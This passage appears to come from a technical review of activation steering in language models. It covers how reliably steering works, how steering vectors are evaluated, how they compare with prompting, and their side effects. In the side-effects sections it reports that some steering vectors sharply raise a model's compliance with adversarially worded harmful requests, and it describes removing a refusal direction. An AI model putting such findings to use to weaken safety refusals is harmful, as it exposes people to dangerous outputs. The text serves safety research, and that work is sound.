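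Comparing a vector with control directions cannot show that the vector is named correctly. A vector that reduces sycophancy should make the model correct users who are wrong and agree with users who are right, whereas a vector for contradicting people would do well only when the user is wrong. Luo and colleagues tested both situations with 64 facts, scoring the answers in two ways for each of two models. When the user was wrong, the vector improved the score in all four cases. When the user was right, it lowered the score in three of the four, which suggests a general tendency to oppose the user.

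Human raters then judged freely written answers about the same facts. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of answers with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right, which looks like real correction. In Qwen, the corresponding increases were 2 points and zero. However, the only case that had passed with automatic scoring was in Qwen, so the two measurements differ on which model the vector makes less sycophantic.

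## How reliably steering produces the intended behaviour

Most steering results so far are averages over many prompts. Someone who wants to rely on a steering vector also needs to know how often it pushes an answer the wrong way and whether it still works when the prompt changes. If the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, they need to know whether the effect also appears in text the model writes freely.

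In a multiple-choice test, one option shows the behaviour ($y^+$) and the other doesn't ($y^-$). The usual measure is the model's propensity, the difference between the logits of the two options:

$$m = f_{y^+} - f_{y^-}$$

Suppose one steering vector raises $m$ by 4 on six of ten questions and lowers it by 1 on the other four. The average shift is +2, the same as for a vector that raises $m$ by 2 on every question, but the first vector shifts $m$ in the wrong direction on 40% of the questions. The average also doesn't show how many answers change. If $m$ starts at −5 on all ten questions, it stays negative with either vector, so no answers change.

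### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this variation for individual inputs, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to risks from AI. They built each vector from 40% of a dataset and tested it on another 50%, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. For each dataset they measured $m$ at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. For example, if $m$ rises steadily from −4 at the lowest strength to 2 at the highest, steerability is 2.

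In every dataset, steerability varied widely between questions, and some questions had a negative slope. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The distribution of steerability also differed between datasets. For the model's willingness to accept changes to its goals, most questions clustered around one positive value. For its preference for small immediate rewards, the questions formed two clusters, so the average described few of them.

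The answer format explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was option B, and others when it was option A. "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter went with the behaviour, so the vectors shouldn't contain a general push toward one letter, but the later layers can still respond differently to the same vector when the letters are swapped. If a vector raises $m$ by 3 when the intended answer is B and lowers it by 1 when it is A, the average change on a balanced test is +1, even though the vector lowers $m$ on half of the questions.

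Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that better training prompts don't solve the problem. They built vectors for 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven types of prompt that combined filled-in answers, instructions and worked examples in different ways. All seven raised $m$ on average, and none was clearly best. But 29% to 43% of test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

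A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to move about 50% of questions the wrong way. A drop of 0.01 also counts the same as a drop of 3. The worst datasets are therefore better described as unsteerable than as steerable in reverse. Even in the six most steerable datasets, where the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way.

The longer thesis on these experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also compares the prompt types question by question. Datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. Correlations for individual questions were much weaker, and some pairs of prompt types had negative ones. So the behaviour largely determines how many questions steering fails on, but which questions those are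 depends on how the researcher built the vector. All the tests used the same one of the seven prompt formats, which may have favoured vectors built from that format.

### New instructions in the prompt

A vector often has to work alongside instructions that weren't there when the researcher built it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. In some tests the two conflicted, for example when they built the vector with an encouraging system prompt and applied it when the user asked for the opposite. They compared each transferred vector with one built for the new setting:

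$$s_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

Here $s(v_A, D_B)$ is the steerability of a vector from setting A on prompts from setting B. If the vector from A has a slope of 1.2 on these prompts and the vector built for B has a slope of 2, relative steerability is 1.2/2 = 0.6.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting mostly stayed easy in the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would be 1 even if every effect had halved. Steering was weaker on average in the new settings, particularly in Qwen.

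Transfer also tended to be worse when the added text had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, although the correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem because people usually steer a model to produce behaviour it doesn't normally show. All of these tests kept the same multiple-choice questions. In the transfer tests of GCM, which used free text and new datasets, success dropped sharply for some behaviours.

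### Variation between models

The 40 datasets ranked similarly by steerability in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 in the original setting and 0.59 in the new ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But the comparison covers only two models, and a method can work better in one than in the other even if the same behaviours are easiest to steer in both.

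In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A task vector is the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with worked examples. It replaces the residual stream at the same place in a prompt without examples. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation between English and four other languages.

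The benchmark was the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. If that accuracy is 80%, a vector that gives 72% accuracy without examples recovers 0.9 of it. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached each level of recovery.

| Method | Half of five-example accuracy | Three-quarters | Nine-tenths | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
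| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because each is the best result over all layers. For function vectors with the best settings, the search also covered eight options for the number of heads and eight for the strength, which gives up to 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations never reached half the accuracy of a prompt with five examples.

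Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern in where function vectors succeeded, except that they often failed at translating from English. Chat training tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. In the task-vector tests, all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters did reasonably well, but differences in architecture didn't predict success. The assumption that only a few heads are responsible for a task didn't hold in one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of them, and kept improving up to 512.

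A third method in the study, DoLa, shows how misleading results from one model family can be. It compares the token probabilities after the last layer with those from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two, without adding a vector. The original paper had tested it only on the first generation of Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the first 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. Of nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse.

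### What predicts success

Researchers can estimate whether a vector is likely to work before they steer with it. Both of the main predictors use the activations already recorded to build the vector.

The first is the agreement among the contrast pairs. With $d_i$ for the difference in activations within pair $i$ and $v$ for their average, agreement is the mean cosine similarity between the two:

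$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v \cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

Two pairs with differences (4, 1) and (4, −1) average to (4, 0), and their agreement is 0.97. Two pairs with differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) average to (1, 0), and their agreement is 0.24. In the second case, the steering vector describes neither pair well because most of each difference cancels out in the average.

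The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two sets of examples. Project every activation onto the line through the two averages, and write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the averages of the projected values and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ for their variances. The discriminability index is then

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

If verse activations average 5 and prose activations average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, $d'$ is 4 and the sets hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 4 instead, $d'$ is 1, and about 31% of the prose activations are closer to the verse average than to the prose average, assuming the values are normally distributed.

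Across the 36 datasets, both measures were significantly correlated with steerability, whether measured by the average shift in $m$ or by the share of questions that moved the right way. But the correlation with the average shift is partly a result of the method. The thesis added every vector at its original length, and cancellation makes a vector shorter when the pairs disagree. In the example above, all four differences have length 4.1, but the two vectors have lengths 4 and 1, so the same $\alpha$ gives a much weaker push in the second case. In the real data, the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and over four times as long in the least steerable ones. The correlation with the share of questions that moved the right way is better evidence, because even a small push in the right direction would increase that share.

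The thesis argues that separation predicts steerability whichever direction one projects the activations onto, and tests this with two kinds of trained classifier. The classifiers' directions separated the two sets of activations almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is expected because each classifier was tested on the same 1,000 activations it was fitted to, and with 4,096 numbers per activation, a perfect boundary nearly always exists. For one classifier, the separation scores weren't significantly correlated with those along the steering vector.

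Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested predictors in six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The denominator is the sum of the variances of all activation components within each of the two sets of examples. Unlike $d'$, it includes variation in every direction. The table shows correlations with steerability across combinations of dataset and layer.

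| Predictor | Range over the six models | All models, dataset held constant | All models, layer held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement among pairs | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity (ease of separating the two sets in few dimensions) | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension (number of dimensions the differences occupy) | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

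The last two columns suggest that the ratio can help choose a layer for a given behaviour (dataset held constant) and identify which behaviours are worth trying to steer (layer held constant), although the rank correlation with the dataset held constant was lower (0.56). The ratio includes the length of the vector, so part of its predictive success may come from the same built-in relation that affects agreement among pairs.

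To find out what the ratio detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from one direction that distinguished the two sets and many others that acted as noise. They could then measure the cosine similarity between the average difference and the true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this similarity, but only −0.33 with the number of active noise directions. This supports the explanation that steering fails when the average difference is poorly aligned with the true direction.

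Both studies stress that these are correlations. The thesis suggests that good separation and successful steering may both result from a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai likewise allow for an unknown common cause. High scores also don't rule out a confounded contrast, since pairs that consistently differ in length can score just as high.

### From multiple choice to free text

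All of the predictors above forecast a change in the logits of two answer tokens. Bhattarai and Alhanai note Rimsky and colleagues' finding that such changes generally accompany changes in free text, but there are exceptions. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more willing to accept changes to itself. When they asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone, it chose "yes" if given "yes" and "no" options, but without options it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

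A single sampled answer can also be misleading. In one example, the researchers steered the model to prefer immediate rewards and gave it the beginning of a sentence, "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The model continued with "latter option" and chose to wait for a better car, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, and "immediate", "shorter" and "short" had a combined probability of 55%, so another sample could easily have favoured the immediate reward.

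Pres and colleagues propose that evaluations of steering should use open-ended text similar to the intended use, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparison between behaviours, and include an informative baseline such as the unsteered model. Their method uses 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, each with one continuation that matches the behaviour and one that opposes it, both written by GPT-4. They measure how steering changes the log-likelihood of each continuation, concentrating on the cases where the unsteered model least favours the behaviour. The table shows the results for the hardest half, on a rescaled measure.

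| Intervention | Rise for matching text | Fall for opposing text |
|---|---|---|
| ITI toward truthfulness | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Contrastive activation addition away from hallucination | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Contrastive activation addition toward hallucination | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Contrastive activation addition toward accepting changes | −0.001 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition toward immediate rewards | −0.03 | 0.05 |

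Reporting a vector's effects on the intended text and on the opposite text separately shows whether it promotes a behaviour or mainly suppresses the opposite. The vector against hallucination mainly made hallucinated text less likely, which may be all that a user wants. The vector for immediate rewards made both kinds of text less likely, yet it would count as a success if only the gap between them were scored.

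Pres and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in this method, which is that GPT-4 wrote the continuations and Llama might never produce similar text. A change in the likelihood of those continuations is closer to real use than a choice between A and B, but it still doesn't show what the steered model would write.

Evaluating the text a steered model writes requires a way to decide whether the behaviour is present. Turner and colleagues counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon" for their wedding vector. This works for topics, but no list of words identifies sycophancy or truthfulness. Most newer studies use a language model as a judge, which can score any describable behaviour. However, if the judge's instructions cover only the target behaviour, it may give high scores to text that repeats the target without answering the question. Its scores can also differ from human ratings, as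 automatic scores did in the sycophancy tests of Luo and colleagues. Judging only one sample per prompt would also have missed the near-tie between "latter" and "immediate".

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector that works may still be a poor choice if an instruction in the prompt works better. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering and prompting on the same tasks in chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested two layers in each model and, for each layer, took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept they created 144 training examples. Half were answers by GPT-4o mini that included the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the model to be steered.

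The steered model then answered ten general instructions for each concept. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three component scores is zero. An answer that describes the bridge fluently but ignores the instruction gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. The researchers chose the steering strength on five of the instructions and reported results on the other five, which avoids the bias of picking the best setting on the test prompts.

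Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Most steering methods scored well below both, and sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means. The ranking was different for detecting whether a text contains a concept, where difference-in-means was among the best methods.

The only steering method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It trains one direction $w$ for detection and steering together. During training, the size of the push depends on how strongly the text already expresses the concept:

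$$h_i' = h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\max(0,\, h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

The sum covers the $k$ tokens with the highest detection scores. If $k$ is 2 and these scores are 3 and 5, the method adds $4w$ at every token.

The benchmark favours prompting in one respect, because each concept has a short description that fits easily into an instruction. Its results are weaker evidence about behaviours that are hard to describe, or about cases where a user tries to override the instruction. The combined score is an average over concepts and instructions, so it doesn't show how often a method makes an answer worse.

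The low ranking of sparse autoencoders may reflect how researchers chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised examples to help select and label features, which then performed almost as well on AxBench as fine-tuning with LoRA. This suggests that the dictionaries already contained useful directions, but that the original labels often identified the wrong ones. But sparse autoencoders lose their main advantage if choosing the features takes labelled examples. Fine-tuning also ranked below prompting, so sparse autoencoders would still trail prompting even if they matched LoRA.

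## Side effects on capability, text quality and safety

AxBench scored answers for relevance, fluency and presence of the target concept. A steering vector can also change things this score doesn't measure, such as the model's accuracy in mathematics or how often it complies with dangerous requests.

### Where side effects come from

Directions for different concepts often overlap, so steering along one also moves the model along others. Suppose the later layers read verse along the direction (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8). Adding the vector (4, 0), which lies entirely along the verse direction, raises the verse reading by 4 and the formality reading by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. A researcher can remove the effect on formality by subtracting the vector's component along the formality direction, but the remaining vector, (2.56, −1.92), raises the verse reading by only 2.56. If $c$ is the cosine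 similarity between the two directions, this correction keeps a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the intended effect, which is 64% here and would be 96% if $c$ were 0.2.

A confounded contrast, such as the one that made answers longer as well as more poetic, has similar results, but they are caused by flaws in the examples. Better examples can't remove an overlap that exists in the model itself.

Even a clean steering vector does damage if it is too large. Each layer normalises the residual stream to a standard size before processing it, so a larger steering vector shrinks everything else in the stream. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream and has relative strength $\eta$, then after normalisation the original content has $1/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ of the standard size and the steering vector has $\eta/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ of it.

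| Relative strength | Size of original content | Size of steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Raising the steering strength from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the steering vector's size and removes less than a tenth of the original content, while raising it from 1 to 3 enlarges the vector by only a third and removes more than half of the original content. This is one reason why increasing the strength first produces more verse and then breaks the text, as in Turner and colleagues' wedding example. Strong steering can also activate normally inactive parts of the network, and the model then has to continue from the broken text it has already written.

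The two causes inside the model behave differently at low strength. A side effect from overlapping directions grows in proportion to the strength and changes sign when the researcher subtracts the vector instead of adding it. The loss of original content grows roughly with the square of the strength, so it is tiny at first, and it occurs whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by measuring Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. Some weak interventions raised accuracy, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. General disturbance would not produce this pattern, so they attribute it to overlap between the steered concept and the tested ability.

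### Comparing methods on target and side effects

That experiment is part of SteerScope, an evaluation suite in which Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on 15 metrics in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2. The methods include two forms of prompting and two of fine-tuning. The targets are 500 concepts from AxBench, with 72 contrast pairs for each.

One metric scores how clearly an answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, strict instruction following, academic knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, common misconceptions, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data.

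To combine the side effects, the team takes the loss on each metric relative to the unsteered model, divides it by the metric's range to get $D_j$, and averages:

$$\text{combined side effects} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j$$

A value of 0.10 means that the eleven metrics got worse by an average of ten percentage points of their ranges.

Among methods with adjustable strength, stronger expression of the concept generally came with larger combined side effects. No activation method, at either model size, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without larger combined side effects. Methods that train their intervention generally had better trade-offs than those that compute a direction from recorded activations, such as difference-in-means.

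The next table compares difference-in-means with prompting on 50 concepts. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2, and the last column uses AxBench's harmonic mean. "Other" is the average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Model and method | Language | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
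| 2B, prompting | Other | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 2B, difference-in-means | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 2B, difference-in-means | Other | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 9B, prompting | English | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 9B, prompting | Other | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 9B, difference-in-means | English | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 9B, difference-in-means | Other | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

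In English, prompting added two to three times as much of the concept and reduced relevance much less. In the other languages, difference-in-means expressed the concept at least as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance roughly doubled. The team chose the steering strength using English prompts, so it may be too high for the other languages. Of the 13 methods with a clear benefit in English on the 2B model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

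The comparison somewhat disadvantages difference-in-means, because the team applied it at layer 20 in both models, and the best layer varies between models. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% through the larger one. Every target is also easy to describe in an instruction, as in AxBench.

The most successful activation method, A-PSR, avoids the first problem by intervening at every layer. It trains its vectors with the same written instruction used for prompting and adjusts the strength from token to token. In English, it added more of the concept than prompting did (1.31 against 0.96 in the 2B model and 1.41 against 1.08 in the 9B model) and had a higher overall gain. But it reduced relevance four to five times as much as prompting did. At the setting with the best overall score, its combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12.

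The combined score's ranking of methods depends on the weight of each metric. Equal weights count social bias twice. They also count instruction following twice, because the relevance and strict instruction following metrics both measure it. Equal weights also let an improvement on one metric offset damage on another. If a vector makes the model refuse more requests of all kinds, the model complies with fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones, and the two changes can cancel out in the score.

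Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated the combined score with a million random sets of weights. They counted prompting as unbeaten when no other method had both a stronger effect on the concept and smaller side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When the weights concentrated on a few metrics, it was unbeaten in 88.6% and 92.1%. So someone who cares about only one or two side effects is more likely to find a method that beats prompting on both concept effect and side effects.

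### Steering within a limit on capability loss

A researcher can set a maximum loss and measure how far steering can go without exceeding it, instead of averaging side effects. Raj did this for contrastive activation addition, with the four models and seven behaviours described earlier.

1. For each behaviour, he builds a vector at every layer from 204 to 900 contrast pairs.
2. He chooses the layer on separate validation questions, by how far the behaviour moves when he adds and subtracts the vector. Capability plays no part in this choice.
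3. At that layer, he tries four positive and four negative strengths. He measures accuracy on MMLU, on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on choosing plausible continuations of everyday events (HellaSwag). Among the strengths that stay within the allowed loss, he takes the one with the largest behavioural gain. If none qualifies, the strength is zero.
4. He freezes the layer and strength and tests them on held-out questions, both for the behaviour and for the three benchmarks. A setting that fails gets no second choice.

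The limit applies to a pessimistic estimate of the loss. With $L_k(\alpha)$ for the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, a strength qualifies for a budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

If accuracy on the worst benchmark falls by 1.2 points and the lower bound on the change is −2.6 points, the steering strength is acceptable when the maximum allowed loss is 3 points, but not when it is 1 point.

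Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 settings for each budget. A nonzero setting passed if the held-out data confirmed that it produced the behavioural gain and stayed within the capability limit.

| Budget | Nonzero settings | Passed | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

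On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the held-out ones. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural gain, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit.

Sampling error may explain some of these failures, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 6% of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is $\sqrt{0.06/1500}$, or 0.6 percentage points. The lower bound is then more than 1 point below zero, so a harmless setting fails. Choosing the strongest qualifying setting also favours settings that qualified by luck.

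Raj's control directions, described earlier, had almost no effect on average, but results varied more across individual settings. He compared each of the 109 distinct nonzero interventions with 20 control directions of each type. The steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for random directions of equal length in 105 cases, and for random directions with an equal effect on unrelated prompts in 92. For vectors with shuffled labels, it did so in only 79 cases, including 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The likely reason, based on SteerCheck's analysis, is that shuffled vectors can closely resemble the real one.

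Other abilities declined even when steering stayed within the limit on three benchmarks. At the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and the loss in text prediction had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the budget. With only 64 problems per setting, the decrease was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. The three benchmarks score given answers, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution under steering at every token, so errors can build up. This may explain some of the difference.

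Steering also changed freely written answers less predictably than multiple-choice answers. A judge model scored the written answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, without being told which came from steered runs. The test used 24 prompts per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
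| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and it raised hallucination whichever way the vector pointed. One would expect that last result if steering damaged the text in general, though Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings. The scores also leave out the worst failures, because he removed 12 of the 288 sets of matched answers before judging. In each of those sets, at least one answer was still going after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, under steering away from refusal or toward hallucination.

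### Refusals and resistance to misuse

If overlapping directions cause side effects, the angle between two steering vectors should predict how steering one behaviour changes another. Raj tested this at seven depths on all 42 ordered pairs of his seven behaviours. Cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the change in the other behaviour. When he ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04. The angle therefore weakly predicts the direction of the change and barely predicts its size.

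Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor in a safety study. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits that are not defined by what a model refuses, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

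With plainly worded requests, steering changed the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. With requests worded to get around the model's safeguards, the rate rose by up to 57 points for some traits and fell by up to 50 for others. A trait's name does not reliably predict its effect on safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models less safe, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them safer.

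In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector also reduced refusals of harmless requests, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. These vectors seem to change how often the models refuse overall, without changing how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

For each model, Li and colleagues measured the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on unsafe answers. In five of the six models the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made the model less safe. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relation. Its reported correlation and p-value imply that the regression used only about nine vectors.

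Li and colleagues then removed the component along the refusal direction from each steering vector. This reduced the average change in unsafe answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap with the refusal direction predicts which vectors are dangerous, but most of their effect on safety does not depend on that component. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, of which they removed only one, and that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

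The influence also runs in the other direction, from refusal to other behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias. They used five steering methods and 18 datasets. For unintended changes they take the root mean square over the $n$ datasets outside the target:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

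If one of four datasets changes by 0.3 and the others stay the same, $E$ is 0.15. $E$ counts both improvements and losses as unintended changes, so they don't offset each other as they can in SteerScope's average. It also gives more weight to a single large change than to several small ones with the same sum.

Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal, the easiest steering target, often made models worse at judging everyday moral dilemmas, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions, by 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Behaviour toward users, such as flattering them or prolonging a conversation, was the most vulnerable area and got worse by up to 76%. These are the largest effects among many combinations of model, method and target, and the researchers do not claim to explain what causes them.

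### Removing the safety cost

The incomplete result from removing the known refusal direction led two members of the same group to search for a better direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn a direction $r$ of length 1 and remove it from the steering vector:

$$v^* = v - (v \cdot r)\,r$$

They choose $r$ by gradient descent, with one objective and two constraints:

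$$\min_r L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{refusal}} \le 0$$

The safety loss is high when steering makes refusal words such as "cannot" less probable at the start of answers to harmful requests. The effect loss measures how much the model's output with the corrected vector differs from its output with the original vector on prompts about the target behaviour. The last constraint prevents refusal words from becoming more probable on harmless requests. The method raises a constraint's weight while the current $r$ violates it and lowers the weight otherwise, so nobody has to tune the weights by hand.

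The main tests used vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and accepting correction, with plain harmful requests and six types of adversarial request. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers at $\alpha = 1$, averaged over all conditions, with the worst condition in brackets.

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
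| Original | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of the average increase in unsafe answers caused by steering. This also held for three types of adversarial request that the optimisation had not used, and at steering strengths several times those used in training. Across all strengths and request types tested, the average rate of unsafe answers was never more than 4.6 points above the unsteered model's.

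The corrected vectors kept most of their intended effect. On average, they produced 105% of the original change in behaviour in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% in Llama 3.1 8B and 88% in Qwen2.5 14B. The weakest result was about 75%, for adding the vectors in the 14B model. The paper's general formula also stretches the corrected vector back to its original length, which may help explain the figures above 100%.

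Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of the vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that steers. If the correction only removed the harmful part, however, unsafe answers would return to the unsteered rate. In Qwen2.5 7B they fell well below it on average, whether the researchers added or subtracted the corrected vector. A simple push toward refusal would lower the rate in one direction and raise it in the other, so the correction must also work in some other way.

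The two constraints are essential. For the vector for accepting correction in Llama 3.1 8B, leaving both out raised mistaken refusals by 50 points and reversed the intended effect, because the model refused to answer most questions. Even with both constraints, corrected vectors in Llama caused up to 4.2 points more mistaken refusals than the original ones on harmless requests that sound dangerous, although the rate stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model's. In a test on the power-seeking vector, removing two directions instead of one made the model slightly safer but cut the intended effect by more than half.

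A corrected vector also does not fix the model's existing weaknesses. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the harmful requests.

### Whether steering fewer components helps

The evidence so far doesn't show that steering only the components that carry a behaviour generally disturbs the rest of the model less, although in principle it should. In the GCM experiments, the selection methods that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to reduce MMLU accuracy the most, while steering every head at $\alpha = 1$ reduced it very little. Similarly, steering Gemma with a refusal vector that had most of its entries set to zero raised perplexity more than steering with the full vector.

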